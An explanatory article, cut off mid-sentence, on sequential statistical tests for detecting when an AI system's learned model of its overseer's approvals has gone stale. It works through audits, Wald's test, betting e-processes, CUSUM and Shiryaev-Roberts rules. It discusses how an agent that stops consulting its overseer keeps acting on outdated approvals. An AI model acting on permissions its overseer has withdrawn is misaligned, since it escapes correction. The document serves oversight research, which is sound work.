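# Sequential statistical tests for detecting that a learned model of an overseer has gone stale

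## What does it mean for a learned model of an overseer to go stale?

Some AI systems act on behalf of a particular person, the overseer, and ask for that person's approval before they do anything consequential. A system can save the overseer time by learning to predict the answers, using what is called an overseer model, and acting on the predictions. This is safe only while the predictions match what the overseer would say today. People change their minds, but a model trained on last spring's answers keeps predicting those answers. An overseer model has gone stale once it disagrees with the overseer's present answers materially more often than it did when its developers accepted it.

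Checking whether the model has gone stale requires fresh answers, meaning ones the overseer gives now, but the model was built to reduce the need for them. Sequential statistical tests suit this situation because they use answers one at a time, as they arrive, and stop once the evidence is strong enough.

### Why a system would stop asking

People who are asked about every action get tired and answer badly. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, one prompt in each session showed a plainly dangerous command. Testers refused it 13.6% of the time overall, but the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026)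 also said that how closely they watch an agent depends on time and fatigue as well as on risk and trust.

Anthropic responded with an automated check that blocks risky actions and allows the rest. It judges risk but does not predict what the individual user would say, so it is not an overseer model in the sense used here. Standing permissions are closer to one. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that lets some class of commands run without a prompt. Such a rule amounts to a very crude overseer model that predicts "yes" for everything in its class indefinitely.

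Many people are reluctant to decide permissions in advance. In Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 35 people without software backgrounds set standing rules for a simulated assistant and chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. A learned predictor seems to offer an alternative, since it can handle each case based on its details without interrupting anyone.

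### An agent that asks less and less

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) defines an idealised agent with an overseer, called the mentor. At any step the agent may defer to the mentor, who then chooses the action.

The agent keeps two collections of hypotheses. One consists of world-models, each of which assigns probabilities to the next observation and reward. The other consists of mentor-models. Each mentor-model is a policy, a rule that assigns probabilities to the mentor's next action given everything that has happened so far. Every hypothesis starts with some prior weight, and Bayes' rule revises the weights. For the mentor-models the revision uses only the steps at which the agent actually asked:

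weight of policy π now ∝ prior weight of π × the product, over all steps k at which the agent asked, of π(action at k | history before k)

To decide whether to ask, the agent proceeds as follows.

1. It takes the most probable world-models until together they hold more than a share β of the weight, say 95%. It then finds the plan whose worst expected reward across those models is highest. Call that worst-case reward Y.
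2. It draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random, in proportion to their current weights, and computes the reward X that it would expect from acting as that mentor-model does in that world-model.
3. It draws a positive random number Z and defers to the mentor if X is greater than Y + Z. It also defers if Y is zero.

The agent asks the mentor when copying the mentor looks better than its own cautious plan by more than a random margin. Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the cautious plan earns at least as much reward as the mentor's policy would. The same holds when the mentor's reward is estimated using any pairing of a world-model and a mentor-model that keeps some weight. Copying the mentor then rarely looks better than the cautious plan by any positive margin, so the probability of asking tends to zero.

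In theory, this agent can cope with a mentor who changes, because a mentor-model takes the whole history as its input. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) points out that a single policy can behave one way on histories shorter than 100 steps and another way on longer ones. A mentor who turns strict at step 10,000 therefore counts as one unchanging policy, and the theorems cover that mentor as long as the policy is among the hypotheses given positive weight at the start.

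An agent may collect too little evidence to detect that its mentor has changed. A mentor-model that is lenient throughout and one that is lenient until step 10,000 and strict afterwards give the same probability to every answer before the change. The ratio of their weights therefore stays at its prior value however many early answers the agent collects. Only a question asked after the change can move the ratio, and by then the agent may rarely ask. Cohen and Hutter's proof shows that, for a mentor-model that keeps its weight, the distance from the mentor's true policy *multiplied by the probability of asking* goes to zero. If the probability of asking goes to zero by itself, so does the product, whatever the distance is, so the proof does not require the mentor-model to be right about a mentor whom the agent no longer consults.

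As β approaches 1, however, the probability that the agent never takes an action the mentor would never take also approaches 1, provided that deciding what the mentor would never do is computationally simple enough. Since the mentor's policy may depend on history, this guarantee extends to prohibitions the mentor adopts late. The agent achieves this through extreme caution about the world, without detecting that the mentor has changed. How close β must be to 1 depends on the prior weight of a world-model in which breaking that particular prohibition ends all reward. The agent is also intractable for all but very simple collections of hypotheses, so the guarantee does not automatically apply to a practical system.

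Other work on asking for help assumes that the mentor never changes its mind. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), the mentor has a fixed policy that depends only on the current input. The algorithm asks for help at random with a constant probability, which is smaller for longer planned runs. It also asks when the current input is far from every stored input for which the mentor chose the action now under consideration. With a suitable setting, the share of decisions that go to the mentor and the expected shortfall against the mentor's safety record both shrink towards zero as the run gets longer.

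Both parts of the algorithm rely on the mentor's policy staying fixed. The stored answers never expire, so an old approval continues to mark nearby inputs as familiar after the mentor has withdrawn it. The random questions continue throughout the run and would pick up a change. But the algorithm scores candidate policies by their total mismatches since the start, so a policy that fitted the mentor for a long time can stay ahead long after it has stopped fitting. Adding the date to the input would let a fixed policy represent a changing mentor, but it would also place late cases far from early ones. The paper's bound on the number of questions grows with the spread of the inputs, so it would then exceed the number of decisions.

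Neither paper is wrong about its own problem, but both aim for an agent that no longer needs to ask the overseer. Such an agent loses the evidence that the overseer has changed, because the better its model of the overseer seems, the fewer new answers it gets that could show the model has become wrong.

### A predictor tested on real people

In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, for example, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people to train an imaginary personal assistant. Each participant answered twenty questions about whether the assistant could share particular data to complete a task. They could choose to share always, share but be asked next time, refuse but be asked next time, or never share. A language model predicts a person's decisions from their earlier ones, some personal details, and recommendations from a second model that looks for people with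 similar decisions.

Wu and colleagues tested it on 7,563 held-out "always" and "never" decisions from 181 participants, and it predicted 85.1% of them correctly. Always predicting "share" would have scored 69%, because that is how often these people agreed to share. Keeping only predictions above a strict confidence threshold raised accuracy to 94.4%, but those predictions covered just 25.9% of the requests, which implies an accuracy of about 82% on the rest.

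The model's accuracy varied widely between people, averaging 97.6% for the best-predicted fifth of participants and 69.7% for the worst-predicted fifth. An error rate that would be alarming for one overseer is normal for another, which is a reason to compare each overseer model's error rate with its own past errors.

All of these figures describe a newly trained model. The training and test questions came from the same survey, which took about 18 minutes, so the figures don't measure how accurate the predictions would be a month later. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that preferences may change with circumstances, for instance when a person stops trusting a company. The system's own behavior may also affect the answers. In their survey, 17.2% of participants never chose "always share" when requests covered only necessary data, compared with 25.6% when the assistant also asked for data it did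 not need.

Wu and colleagues suggest acting on the confident predictions and passing the uncertain ones to the user. This is sensible, but it skews the feedback. The user gives new answers only when the model is unsure, so none cover the quarter of requests on which it acts alone. The confidence score also gives little warning, because the language model rates its own predictions on the basis of old decisions, and nothing makes that rating fall when the user changes.

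### What an audit records

The way round this is to ask anyway, on some cases that the system could have settled by prediction. Putting a case to the overseer in order to compare the answer with the prediction is an audit. For the audit numbered i, define

Dᵢ = 1 if the prediction and the fresh answer differ, and Dᵢ = 0 if they agree.

A run of audits produces a sequence of zeros and ones, with a one for each case on which the learned model and the overseer disagree. The disagreement rate is the share of all cases on which they would disagree. If the audited cases are a fair sample of all cases, the share of ones estimates this rate.

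The overseer should answer without seeing the prediction. In the study by Wu and colleagues, when the assistant presented unnecessary data as necessary and participants accepted this claim, they agreed to share the data 78.2% of the time. Seeing the prediction could similarly sway the overseer towards agreeing with it, which would hide the disagreement that the audit is meant to detect.

Scoring every disagreement as 1 gives a wrongly granted permission the same weight as a wrongly refused one, although the first may be far more harmful. A designer who cares mostly about wrongly granted permissions can define D to count only those, and the statistics work the same way.

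The baseline is the disagreement rate measured while the overseer model was known to be current. It is almost never zero, partly because people are not always consistent. In Yan's study, when participants decided on each action as it came up, the outcomes matched their own earlier preferences only about 75% of the time. A low baseline does not show that a model has learned much. A predictor that used no information about users and answered "approve" to every Claude Code prompt would disagree with them only 3% of the time.

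Suppose an overseer model disagrees with its overseer on a baseline of 10% of cases while it is current, and on 25% after a change. Its operators would want to know about a rise that large. How large a rise matters is a practical judgement, not a statistical one, and depends on how much error they can tolerate. A model that was wrong on 25% of cases from the start would be poor but not stale, because its error rate would not have risen.

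Suppose the operators collect 20 audits and raise an alarm if they find five or more disagreements. A current model produces two disagreements on average and a stale one produces five, but the count varies by chance. If nothing has changed, there is still about a 4% chance of five or more disagreements, which would cause a false alarm and make the overseer answer a needless round of retraining questions. If the disagreement rate has risen to 25%, there is about a 41% chance of four or fewer, in which case the operators miss the change. With the number of audits fixed, changing the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. Lowering it to four disagreements, for example, cuts the chance of a missed change to about 23% but raises the chance of a false alarm to about 13%.

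| Alarm rule for 20 audits | False alarm (rate still 10%) | Missed change (rate now 25%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or more disagreements | 4% | 41% |
| 4 or more disagreements | 13% | 23% |

The detection delay is the number of audits, or of decisions, between the change and the alarm, and a few audits can span many decisions. If the system audits one decision in a hundred, a delay of 20 audits lasts 2,000 decisions. In that time a stale model makes about 500 predictions that the overseer would reject, where a current one would make about 200. Nearly all of the extra 300 take effect without anyone reviewing them.

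### Three ways for disagreement to rise

One explanation for a jump from 10% to 25% is that the overseer has changed their mind. They may have grown stricter after a bad experience, or begun to trust a service they used to avoid, so the old predictions no longer fit.

The cases may have changed instead. Wu and colleagues' predictor was right every time about sharing hobbies and interests, but only 59.1% of the time about payment details. Suppose that an overseer model disagrees with its overseer on 5% of routine requests and 45% of financial ones. If one request in eight is financial, the overall disagreement rate is 10%. If the overseer then starts a business and half of the requests become financial, the rate rises to 25%, even though the overseer's answer and the model's prediction for any given request would be the same as before.

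Someone may also have altered the predictor, as when a supplier replaces the underlying language model or an engineer shortens the record of past decisions that it reads. Wu and colleagues found that accuracy was 85.1% with a participant's full history and 77.7% with only one to four past questions. Cutting the record that far would raise disagreement from about 15% to about 22%, even if the person and the requests stayed the same.

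In all three situations the model is stale by the definition above, since it now disagrees with the overseer more than it did at acceptance, but the repairs differ. If the overseer's views have changed, the overseer needs to answer the old questions again. If the cases are unfamiliar, the model needs the overseer's answers to those cases. If the predictor was altered, restoring the previous version may be enough, with no new answers from the overseer. The string of zeros and ones can look identical in all three situations, so a test that uses only that string can detect that disagreement has risen but cannot identify the cause.

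## How does a sequential test reach a verdict from a few fresh answers?

An operator who audits 20 decisions and finds four disagreements will want to ask a few more questions before deciding whether the model is stale. An operator who finds five disagreements in the first eight will want to stop there. Both instincts are sensible, but acting on them with an ordinary fixed-size test raises its false-alarm rate above the intended level.

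### Every look is another chance of a false alarm

If the alarm is set at five disagreements in 20 audits, the risk of a false alarm grows from 4% in one batch to about 36% over ten batches. Repeatedly testing one growing set of answers also raises the risk, but more slowly, because each test shares most of its data with the one before.

Statistics in Seattle's *Weekend at Bernoulli's* (2014) simulated someone who tosses a fair coin and tests after every toss, at the 5% level, whether the coin is biased. The test wrongly found bias within 50 tosses in 17% of runs, within 100 tosses in 23%, and within 150 in 26%. With more tosses, this rate approaches 100%, because an ordinary test reports bias when the count is more than a fixed number of standard deviations from its expected value, and random fluctuations eventually exceed any fixed number. Similarly, if an ordinary test is repeated after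 every fresh answer from the overseer, it will eventually report that the model is stale even when the model is current.

The statistician Francis Anscombe called this "sampling to a foregone conclusion". Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, give the example of a well-known psychology study of "power posing", whose lead author later disavowed the result, partly because her team had checked for an effect while running about 25 subjects, then 10, then 7, then 5.

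One remedy is to use a stricter threshold at each look. Gluud and Thorlund (2025), in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis of trial data*, describe how McPherson showed that ten unadjusted looks raise a 5% false-alarm rate to nearly 20%, and that testing at 1.07% on each look brings it back to 5%. This works only if the investigators fix the number of looks in advance, which an operator who audits a few decisions a day would rather not do.

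### Wald's test

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test allows a look after every answer. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, set out the method, which compares two definite hypotheses. Here they are that the model is current and disagrees with the overseer on 10% of cases, or that it is stale and disagrees on 25%. After n audits with d disagreements, the likelihood ratio is

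Λ = (0.25 / 0.10)ᵈ × (0.75 / 0.90)ⁿ⁻ᵈ

The likelihood ratio Λ is how many times more probable the observed answers are if the model is stale than if it is current. The operators choose an upper bound B and a lower bound A. They raise an alarm when Λ reaches B, declare the model current when Λ falls to A, and otherwise audit another case.

A short argument connects the bounds to the error rates. Write α for the probability of a false alarm and β for the probability of missing a stale model. Consider all the sequences of answers that end in an alarm. Each has a likelihood ratio of at least B, so it is at least B times as probable from a stale model as from a current one. The same must hold for their total probability. A stale model triggers the alarm with probability 1 − β and a current one with probability α, so

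1 − β ≥ B × α

The same reasoning applied to the sequences that end in "current" gives β ≤ A × (1 − α). Wald treated both as equalities and solved for the bounds:

B = (1 − β) / α  and  A = β / (1 − α)

With both error rates at 5%, B is 19 and A is 1/19.

Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. Each disagreement adds log 2.5, or about 0.92, to the log likelihood ratio, and each agreement subtracts about 0.18. The bounds become +2.94 and −2.94. It takes about five agreements to offset one disagreement because disagreement is fairly unusual for a current model, while agreement is common under both hypotheses.

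Suppose the operators get the following answers.

| Audit | Fresh answer | Log likelihood ratio | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | agrees | −0.18 | 0.83 |
| 2 | agrees | −0.36 | 0.69 |
| 3 | disagrees | 0.55 | 1.7 |
| 4 | agrees | 0.37 | 1.4 |
| 5 | agrees | 0.19 | 1.2 |
| 6 | disagrees | 1.10 | 3.0 |
| 7 | agrees | 0.92 | 2.5 |
| 8 | agrees | 0.74 | 2.1 |
| 9 | disagrees | 1.65 | 5.2 |
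| 10 | disagrees | 2.57 | 13.1 |
| 11 | agrees | 2.39 | 10.9 |
| 12 | agrees | 2.21 | 9.1 |
| 13 | disagrees | 3.12 | 22.7 |

The thirteenth answer takes the total past 2.94, so the test raises an alarm. The quickest possible alarm takes four disagreements in a row, while the quickest all-clear takes 17 agreements in a row. A current model produces those 17 agreements about 17% of the time, and a stale one less than 1% of the time.

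The likelihood ratio in the table jumped from 9.1 to 22.7 without stopping at 19. Statisticians call this overshoot, and it makes Wald's equalities only approximate. Fischer and Ramdas (2024), in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot*, point out that his bounds keep the sum of the two error rates below α + β but do not guarantee each one separately. Bounds of 1/α and β guarantee both. In the running example these are 20 and 1/20, only slightly wider than 19 and 1/19. Any excess beyond the bound is of no use to the test, so Fischer and Ramdas trim it and scale up the individual steps to compensate. The resulting test never stops later than the one with guaranteed bounds and often stops sooner.

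### How many audits it takes

The length of the test depends on how fast the log likelihood ratio moves. If the model is stale, the average change per audit is

0.25 × 0.916 − 0.75 × 0.182 ≈ 0.092

This is the information per audit, also called the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the stale distribution from the current one. If the model is current, the average change is about −0.072. The survey *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) treats this reversal of drift, from negative before a change to positive after it, as the basic property that detection methods rely on.

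The expected number of audits is the average distance the running total travels divided by its average step. For a stale model, the total ends near +2.94 with probability 95% and near −2.94 with probability 5%, an average of 2.65. Dividing by the average step of 0.092 gives about 29 audits. For a current model, the same calculation gives 2.65 / 0.072, or about 37. Overshoot makes the true averages a few audits longer. A fixed-size test with the same error rates needs about 65 audits every time. This saving is in line with the 50% or more reported for many cases in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential probability ratio test*.

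Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no test with both error rates as low needs fewer observations on average than this one, whether the model is current or stale. An individual run may still be long, and the theorem covers only the two disagreement rates specified in the test.

The test has difficulty when the true disagreement rate lies between the two hypothesized rates. At about 16.6%, the gains from disagreements and the losses from agreements cancel on average, so the log likelihood ratio has no drift. The expected length is then about 52 audits, before allowing for overshoot, and the two verdicts are almost equally likely. For some other pairs of hypotheses, the expected length in this middle region exceeds that of the fixed-size test.

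Election auditors face this problem when they check a reported result by drawing paper ballots at random. One standard method, BRAVO, is Wald's test with the reported vote share as the alternative. *A Unified Evaluation of Two-Candidate Ballot-Polling Election Auditing Methods* (2020) warns that the test can perform poorly when the reported winner won by less than reported. Auditors can guard against this by using a somewhat smaller share than the reported one as the alternative.

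An operator monitoring an overseer model has no reported result to start from, so they don't know in advance whether a change in the overseer's mind will raise disagreement to 15%, 25% or 50%. If the rate rises to 15%, the score in a test built for 25% drifts slowly downwards, by about 0.018 per audit, and the verdict will usually be that the model is current.

### Betting against "no change"

An alternative is to treat the audits as a betting game. A gambler starts with one unit of money and, before each audit, bets that the overseer will disagree with the prediction. The odds are fair if the disagreement rate is still 10%. If the gambler's money grows substantially, that is good evidence that the rate is above 10%.

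After each audit, the gambler's wealth W changes as follows:

new W = old W × (1 + λ × (D − 0.10))

D is the audit result, 1 or 0 as before, and λ is the size of the bet. With λ = 1, a disagreement multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1.9 and an agreement multiplies it by 0.9. If the disagreement rate is 10%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 1.9 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1, so the gambler breaks even on average. The same is true for any other λ. Since the aim is to detect a rise, λ is never negative, and it stays below 10 so that one agreement cannot reduce the wealth to zero.

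The alarm goes off when wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a false-alarm probability of 5%. The proof that this works rests on an inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939. Suppose the model is current and the gambler decides to stop on reaching 20 units, or after N audits if that never happens. No stopping rule can turn a fair game into a profitable one, so the average final wealth is still 1. Wealth is never negative, so the runs that stopped at 20 or more contribute at least 20 × P(wealth reaches 20) to that average. Therefore

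20 × P(wealth reaches 20) ≤ 1

and the probability is at most 1/20. N does not appear in the bound, so it holds however long the game goes on. If the true rate is below 10%, the game is unfavourable to the gambler and false alarms are rarer still.

A wealth process of this kind is an e-process, a running measure of evidence whose average is at most 1 whenever one chooses to stop, provided nothing has changed. The operators can therefore look after every answer, stop early, or carry on after a near miss, and the 5% guarantee still holds. Ramdas and colleagues contrast this with Wald's original design, in which the target error rates fix the stopping rule beforehand. Without a lower bound, though, the only verdict the betting test can reach is that the model is stale.

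Wald's likelihood ratio is one of these bets. Setting λ = 0.15 / (0.10 × 0.90), or about 1.67, makes the multiplier 2.5 for a disagreement and 0.83 for an agreement. The last column of the table of thirteen answers is therefore the wealth of a gambler who uses this λ every time, and that wealth passes 20 on the same audit as Wald's ratio.

If the new rate is 25%, a bet of 1.67 gives the fastest average growth in the logarithm of wealth. Maximising average wealth itself would be a mistake, because at that rate it means staking almost everything on every round, and the first agreement would then wipe out nearly all the wealth. The logarithm penalises such losses, and its average growth also roughly determines how many audits it takes for wealth to reach 20.

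### Choosing the bets

The best bet depends on how much the disagreement rate has changed. If the new rate is p, the best bet is λ = (p − 0.10) / 0.09.

| Rate after the change | Best λ | Log growth per audit with the best λ | Log growth per audit with λ = 1.67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.56 | 0.012 | −0.018 |
| 25% | 1.67 | 0.092 | 0.092 |
| 50% | 4.44 | 0.511 | 0.367 |

The gambler can learn p along the way. Every round is fair, however the gambler chooses the bet, as long as the bet uses only earlier answers. A gambler who saw the next answer before betting could bet 5 on every disagreement and nothing on every agreement. The average multiplier for a current model would then be 1.45, and a false alarm would eventually be certain.

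A simple method estimates the disagreement rate from past audits and bets as though the estimate were correct. The estimate needs some smoothing, because if the first audit is a disagreement, the raw rate is 100%. A bettor using that rate would stake everything, and a single agreement would then reduce wealth to zero permanently. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, suggest capping the bet at half or three quarters of the largest possible one.

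Padding can also take the form of imaginary earlier audits. Suppose the gambler starts as if four audits had already produced one disagreement, then updates the estimate after each real audit. On the thirteen answers in the table, the gambler's wealth reaches 14.5, compared with 22.7 for someone who knew from the start to bet on a 25% disagreement rate. There is no alarm yet, but a disagreement on the next audit would raise the gambler's wealth to about 51.

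The gambler can also split the stake equally among the three bets in the table above and let each third grow separately. The total is an average of three fair games, so it is fair too. *Optimal Priors for Betting Tests with Bounded Payoffs* (2026) uses the same argument for a mixture of any number of fixed bets. On the thirteen answers, the total comes to 18.6. The combined wealth is always at least a third of what the best of the three bets would have earned alone, a modest loss for not having to guess the size of the change.

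Election auditors also learn how to bet from data, using a method called ALPHA to guess the average of the remaining ballots from the reported result and the ballots already examined. *New Algorithms and Applications for Risk-Limiting Audits* (2023) explains that a more accurate guess lets the auditor examine fewer ballots, and that even a poor guess leaves the error guarantee intact. An operator can therefore try different betting rules without losing the limit on false alarms, as long as the rule is chosen before the answers arrive.

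### What both tests take for granted

Wald's calculation assumes that audits are independent and that the disagreement rate stays the same throughout. The betting test's guarantee holds under a slightly weaker assumption, that the chance of disagreement on the next audit is at most 10% whatever the earlier answers were. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas show that such guarantees hold even if an adversary chooses each observation's distribution after seeing the bet, as long as its average stays at the stated value. The gain is smaller for yes-or-no answers, because if the chance of disagreement is exactly 10% regardless of the past, the audits are independent anyway. The betting test still allows the chance to vary below 10%, or D to be a graded score between 0 and 1.

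Both tests can raise false alarms when similar cases arrive in bunches. The overseer model in the earlier example is wrong on 5% of routine requests, 45% of financial ones, and 10% overall. If ten financial requests in a row come up for audit, a fixed bet of 1.67 gains about 3.1 in log wealth on average. That is enough to raise an alarm from the test's starting wealth, even though the mix of requests over the whole year has not changed.

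The operators can take a finished batch of, say, 1,000 decisions and audit them in random order, so that bunching within the batch no longer matters. The test's hypothesis is then that the overseer would disagree with at most 100 of them. If the first 20 audits produce five disagreements, at most 95 can remain among the other 980 under that hypothesis, so the fair rate for the next bet drops from 10% to 9.7%. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas work out this version in full. The verdict applies only to that batch, so a week made up mostly of financial requests could rightly raise an alarm.

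Both tests also treat the 10% baseline as known, but in practice it is an estimate. If the acceptance check found 20 disagreements in 200 audits, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 15%. If it was really 12% all along, a gambler who learns to make small bets will slowly get rich, perhaps over more than a thousand audits, and the alarm will eventually sound although nothing has changed. The rate is indeed not 10%, but the operators wanted to know whether it had risen.

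In *E-valuator*, Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026) deal with unknown distributions by calibrating the alarm threshold. Their test watches an AI agent work through a task and uses another model's score for each step to try to detect early that the final answer will be wrong. They estimate the likelihood ratio from past runs. An estimated ratio may not be a fair bet, so they do not rely on the threshold of 1/α. Instead, they record the highest value the ratio reached in each successful past run and set the threshold high enough that few such runs would cross it. Across six datasets and three agents, this controlled false alarms better than the alternatives they tried.

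The approach suits agents that complete many short tasks. With a 5% false-alarm target and 95% confidence in the threshold, it needs at least 59 successful runs for calibration. For an overseer model, each run would be a series of audits made while the model was known to be current, and few overseers would agree to 59 such series.

### Leaving room for harmless changes

A tolerance margin is more practical. The operators decide how large a rise they are willing to ignore and set the fair odds at the baseline plus that amount. With a margin of five percentage points, the update becomes

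new W = old W × (1 + λ × (D − 0.15))

The gambler now makes money on average only if the rate exceeds 15%. The false-alarm guarantee covers every rate up to that level, so it still holds if the baseline is slightly wrong or a real change is too small to matter. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) argues for this kind of test in deployed machine learning generally. Many changes in the data are harmless, and an alarm for each would call in human experts or trigger retraining unnecessarily.

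The margin nearly triples the number of audits the test needs to detect a rate of 25%. With the odds set at 15%, the best bet is about 0.78, and the information per audit falls from 0.092 to 0.034. The thirteen answers that raised wealth to 22.7 without a margin raise it only to 4.7 with one. A margin of two points would leave 0.064 per audit, but it would not cover the uncertainty in a baseline measured on 200 cases. Measuring the baseline more precisely at acceptance allows a narrower margin, so the test needs fewer audits later.

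The margin can apply to each audit, as it does here, or to an average over time. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) defines a change as harmful if it pushes the average error since monitoring began above the baseline plus the tolerance. Under this definition, a brief rise in errors doesn't count as harmful, but a lasting rise can go unnoticed if it follows a long period of low error. If the error rate is 10% for 100 audits and then jumps to 25%, the running average takes about 50 more audits to pass 15%.

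A fixed bet has a similar weakness. While the model is current, a bet of 1.67 against a 10% baseline loses about 0.072 in log wealth per audit, or about 7.2 over 100 audits. If the model then goes stale and the rate rises to 25%, recovering that loss takes about 78 audits. This matters little when the operators want a verdict on one batch of answers, but a system that runs for months needs a test that restarts.

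## How is a change caught when monitoring never stops?

The longer an overseer model has been current, the longer a one-off test takes to detect that it has gone stale. With the fixed bet of 1.67, the gambler's log wealth is about −36 after 500 quiet audits. If disagreement then rises to 25%, the test needs about 425 more audits to recover the loss and reach the alarm level of 3. A test started on the day of the change would need about 32, but the operators don't know which day that is.

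### Page's CUSUM rule

In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed a simple method for factory inspection called CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum". It works as follows for audits of an overseer model.

1. Start a score S at zero.
2. After each audit, add the log likelihood ratio of the answer, which is +0.92 for a disagreement and −0.18 for an agreement.
3. If S has fallen below zero, put it back to zero.
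4. Raise an alarm when S reaches a chosen level h.

In one line, the update is

S = max(0, S + log likelihood ratio of the latest answer)

The third step prevents a long run of agreements from offsetting later disagreements. Suppose h is 4, and 500 uneventful audits are followed by the thirteen answers from the earlier example and then one more disagreement.

| Audits | Fresh answers | One-off log wealth | CUSUM score S |
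|---|---|---|---|
| up to 500 | mostly agree | −36.2 | 0 |
| 501–502 | agree, agree | −36.6 | 0 |
| 503 | disagrees | −35.7 | 0.92 |
| 504–505 | agree, agree | −36.0 | 0.55 |
| 506 | disagrees | −35.1 | 1.47 |
| 507–508 | agree, agree | −35.5 | 1.10 |
| 509–510 | disagree, disagree | −33.7 | 2.94 |
| 511–512 | agree, agree | −34.0 | 2.57 |
| 513 | disagrees | −33.1 | 3.49 |
| 514 | disagrees | −32.2 | 4.40 |

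CUSUM raises an alarm at audit 514, when the one-off test has barely begun to recover. *Testing randomness* (2019) notes that statisticians often interpret CUSUM as a repeated version of Wald's test. CUSUM starts again where Wald's test would stop and accept the model as current. Fremdt (2013), in *Asymptotic Distribution of the Delay Time in Page's Sequential Procedure*, quantified CUSUM's advantage over an ordinary cumulative sum when the change comes late.

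The alarm level sets the balance between false alarms and delay. In the running example, the averages are roughly these.

| Alarm level h | Audits until a false alarm (rate still 10%) | Audits from change to alarm (rate now 25%) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 375 | 27 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 37 |
| 6.9 | 20,000 | 69 |

CUSUM is also better than Wald's test at detecting a change smaller than the one it was designed for. If disagreement rises only to 15%, Wald's test usually accepts the model as current. CUSUM with h at 4 never does, and a chance cluster of disagreements eventually triggers its alarm, after about 170 audits on average.

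### Measuring false alarms and delay

The middle column of that table shows the average run length, the standard measure of false alarms in continuous monitoring. Xie and colleagues explain that the waiting time for a false alarm is close to exponentially distributed when the alarm level is high. If the average is 1,000 audits, the chance of a false alarm is therefore about 10% in the first 100 audits and about 63% in the first 1,000.

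Delay is harder to summarise because it depends on when the change comes and what the earlier answers were. Gary Lorden proposed taking the worst case over both. For CUSUM, the worst case is when S is zero at the moment of change, because S never falls below zero. The delays in the table are averages from that starting point.

Lorden proved in 1971 that, as false alarms become very rare, no rule can have a worst-case delay much below

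log(average run length) / information per audit

and that CUSUM achieves this. George Moustakides later proved a stronger result, which Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, describe in their survey. Among all rules with at least a given average run length, CUSUM has exactly the smallest worst-case delay, however frequent or rare the false alarms. *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022) states the same result. Both theorems assume independent audits and known disagreement rates before and after the change.

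Lorden's formula estimates the delay poorly at moderate run lengths. For an average run length of 1,000 it gives 75 audits, about twice the true figure of 37. But it describes well how the delay grows as false alarms become rarer. Making them ten times rarer adds log 10 / 0.092, or about 25 audits, so operators can greatly reduce false alarms with a fairly small increase in delay.

### Shiryaev's rule and a prior on when views change

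Albert Shiryaev's rule directly calculates the probability that the change has already happened. This requires a prior, which is an assumption about when the overseer's views are likely to change, made before seeing any answers. The usual prior is a constant chance ρ of a change before each audit.

Let p be the current probability that the views have changed. Before the next answer, the rule allows for a change since the last one:

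q = p + (1 − p) × ρ

It then updates on the answer by Bayes' rule, where L is 2.5 for a disagreement and 0.83 for an agreement:

new p = q × L / (q × L + 1 − q)

The alarm goes off when p, the probability that the overseer has already changed, reaches a threshold such as 95%. At that threshold, at most 5% of alarms are false if the prior is right. Shiryaev proved that when the threshold makes the false-alarm probability exactly equal to the permitted limit, no other rule within that limit has a shorter average delay.

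ρ is hard to choose. Starting from p = 0, the same thirteen answers give a 15% probability that the overseer's views have changed if the prior is one change per 1,000 audits, and 65% if it is one per 100. A tenfold difference in the prior moves the average alarm by around 30 audits. Few operators will have seen one person's views change often enough to estimate the rate. A constant rate also ignores events that make a change more likely, such as a data breach at a company the overseer used to trust.

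The Shiryaev-Roberts rule removes the prior by letting ρ shrink to zero. After rescaling, the update becomes

R = (1 + R) × L

starting from R = 0. The 1 added at each audit stands for the possibility that the change happened just before it. R is therefore the sum of the likelihood ratios for every possible starting date, whereas CUSUM uses only the largest of them. If the alarm goes off when R reaches 1,000, the average run length is at least 1,000. The thirteen answers take R to about 168.

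The Shiryaev-Roberts sum does best on a less pessimistic measure of delay proposed by Moshe Pollak. This measure still uses the worst time of change, but it averages over the answers before the change instead of assuming the worst ones. Veeravalli and Banerjee report that the sum's delay on this measure stays within a constant of the best possible as false alarms become rarer.

### E-detectors

All these rules use a likelihood ratio, so they need a specific disagreement rate for the period after the change. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) replaces the likelihood ratio with an e-process, the betting wealth described earlier. It is as if a new gambler arrived before every audit with one unit of money and started betting against "no change". The gambler who arrives just as the overseer's views change has lost no money on earlier audits.

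An e-detector combines the gamblers' wealth. Adding it all up gives a version of Shiryaev-Roberts, and taking the richest gambler gives a version of CUSUM. The false-alarm guarantee has a short proof. While the model is current, no gambler can expect to gain, so the total money at any stopping time averages no more than the number of gamblers who have arrived, which is the number of audits. If the alarm goes off when the total reaches 1,000, then

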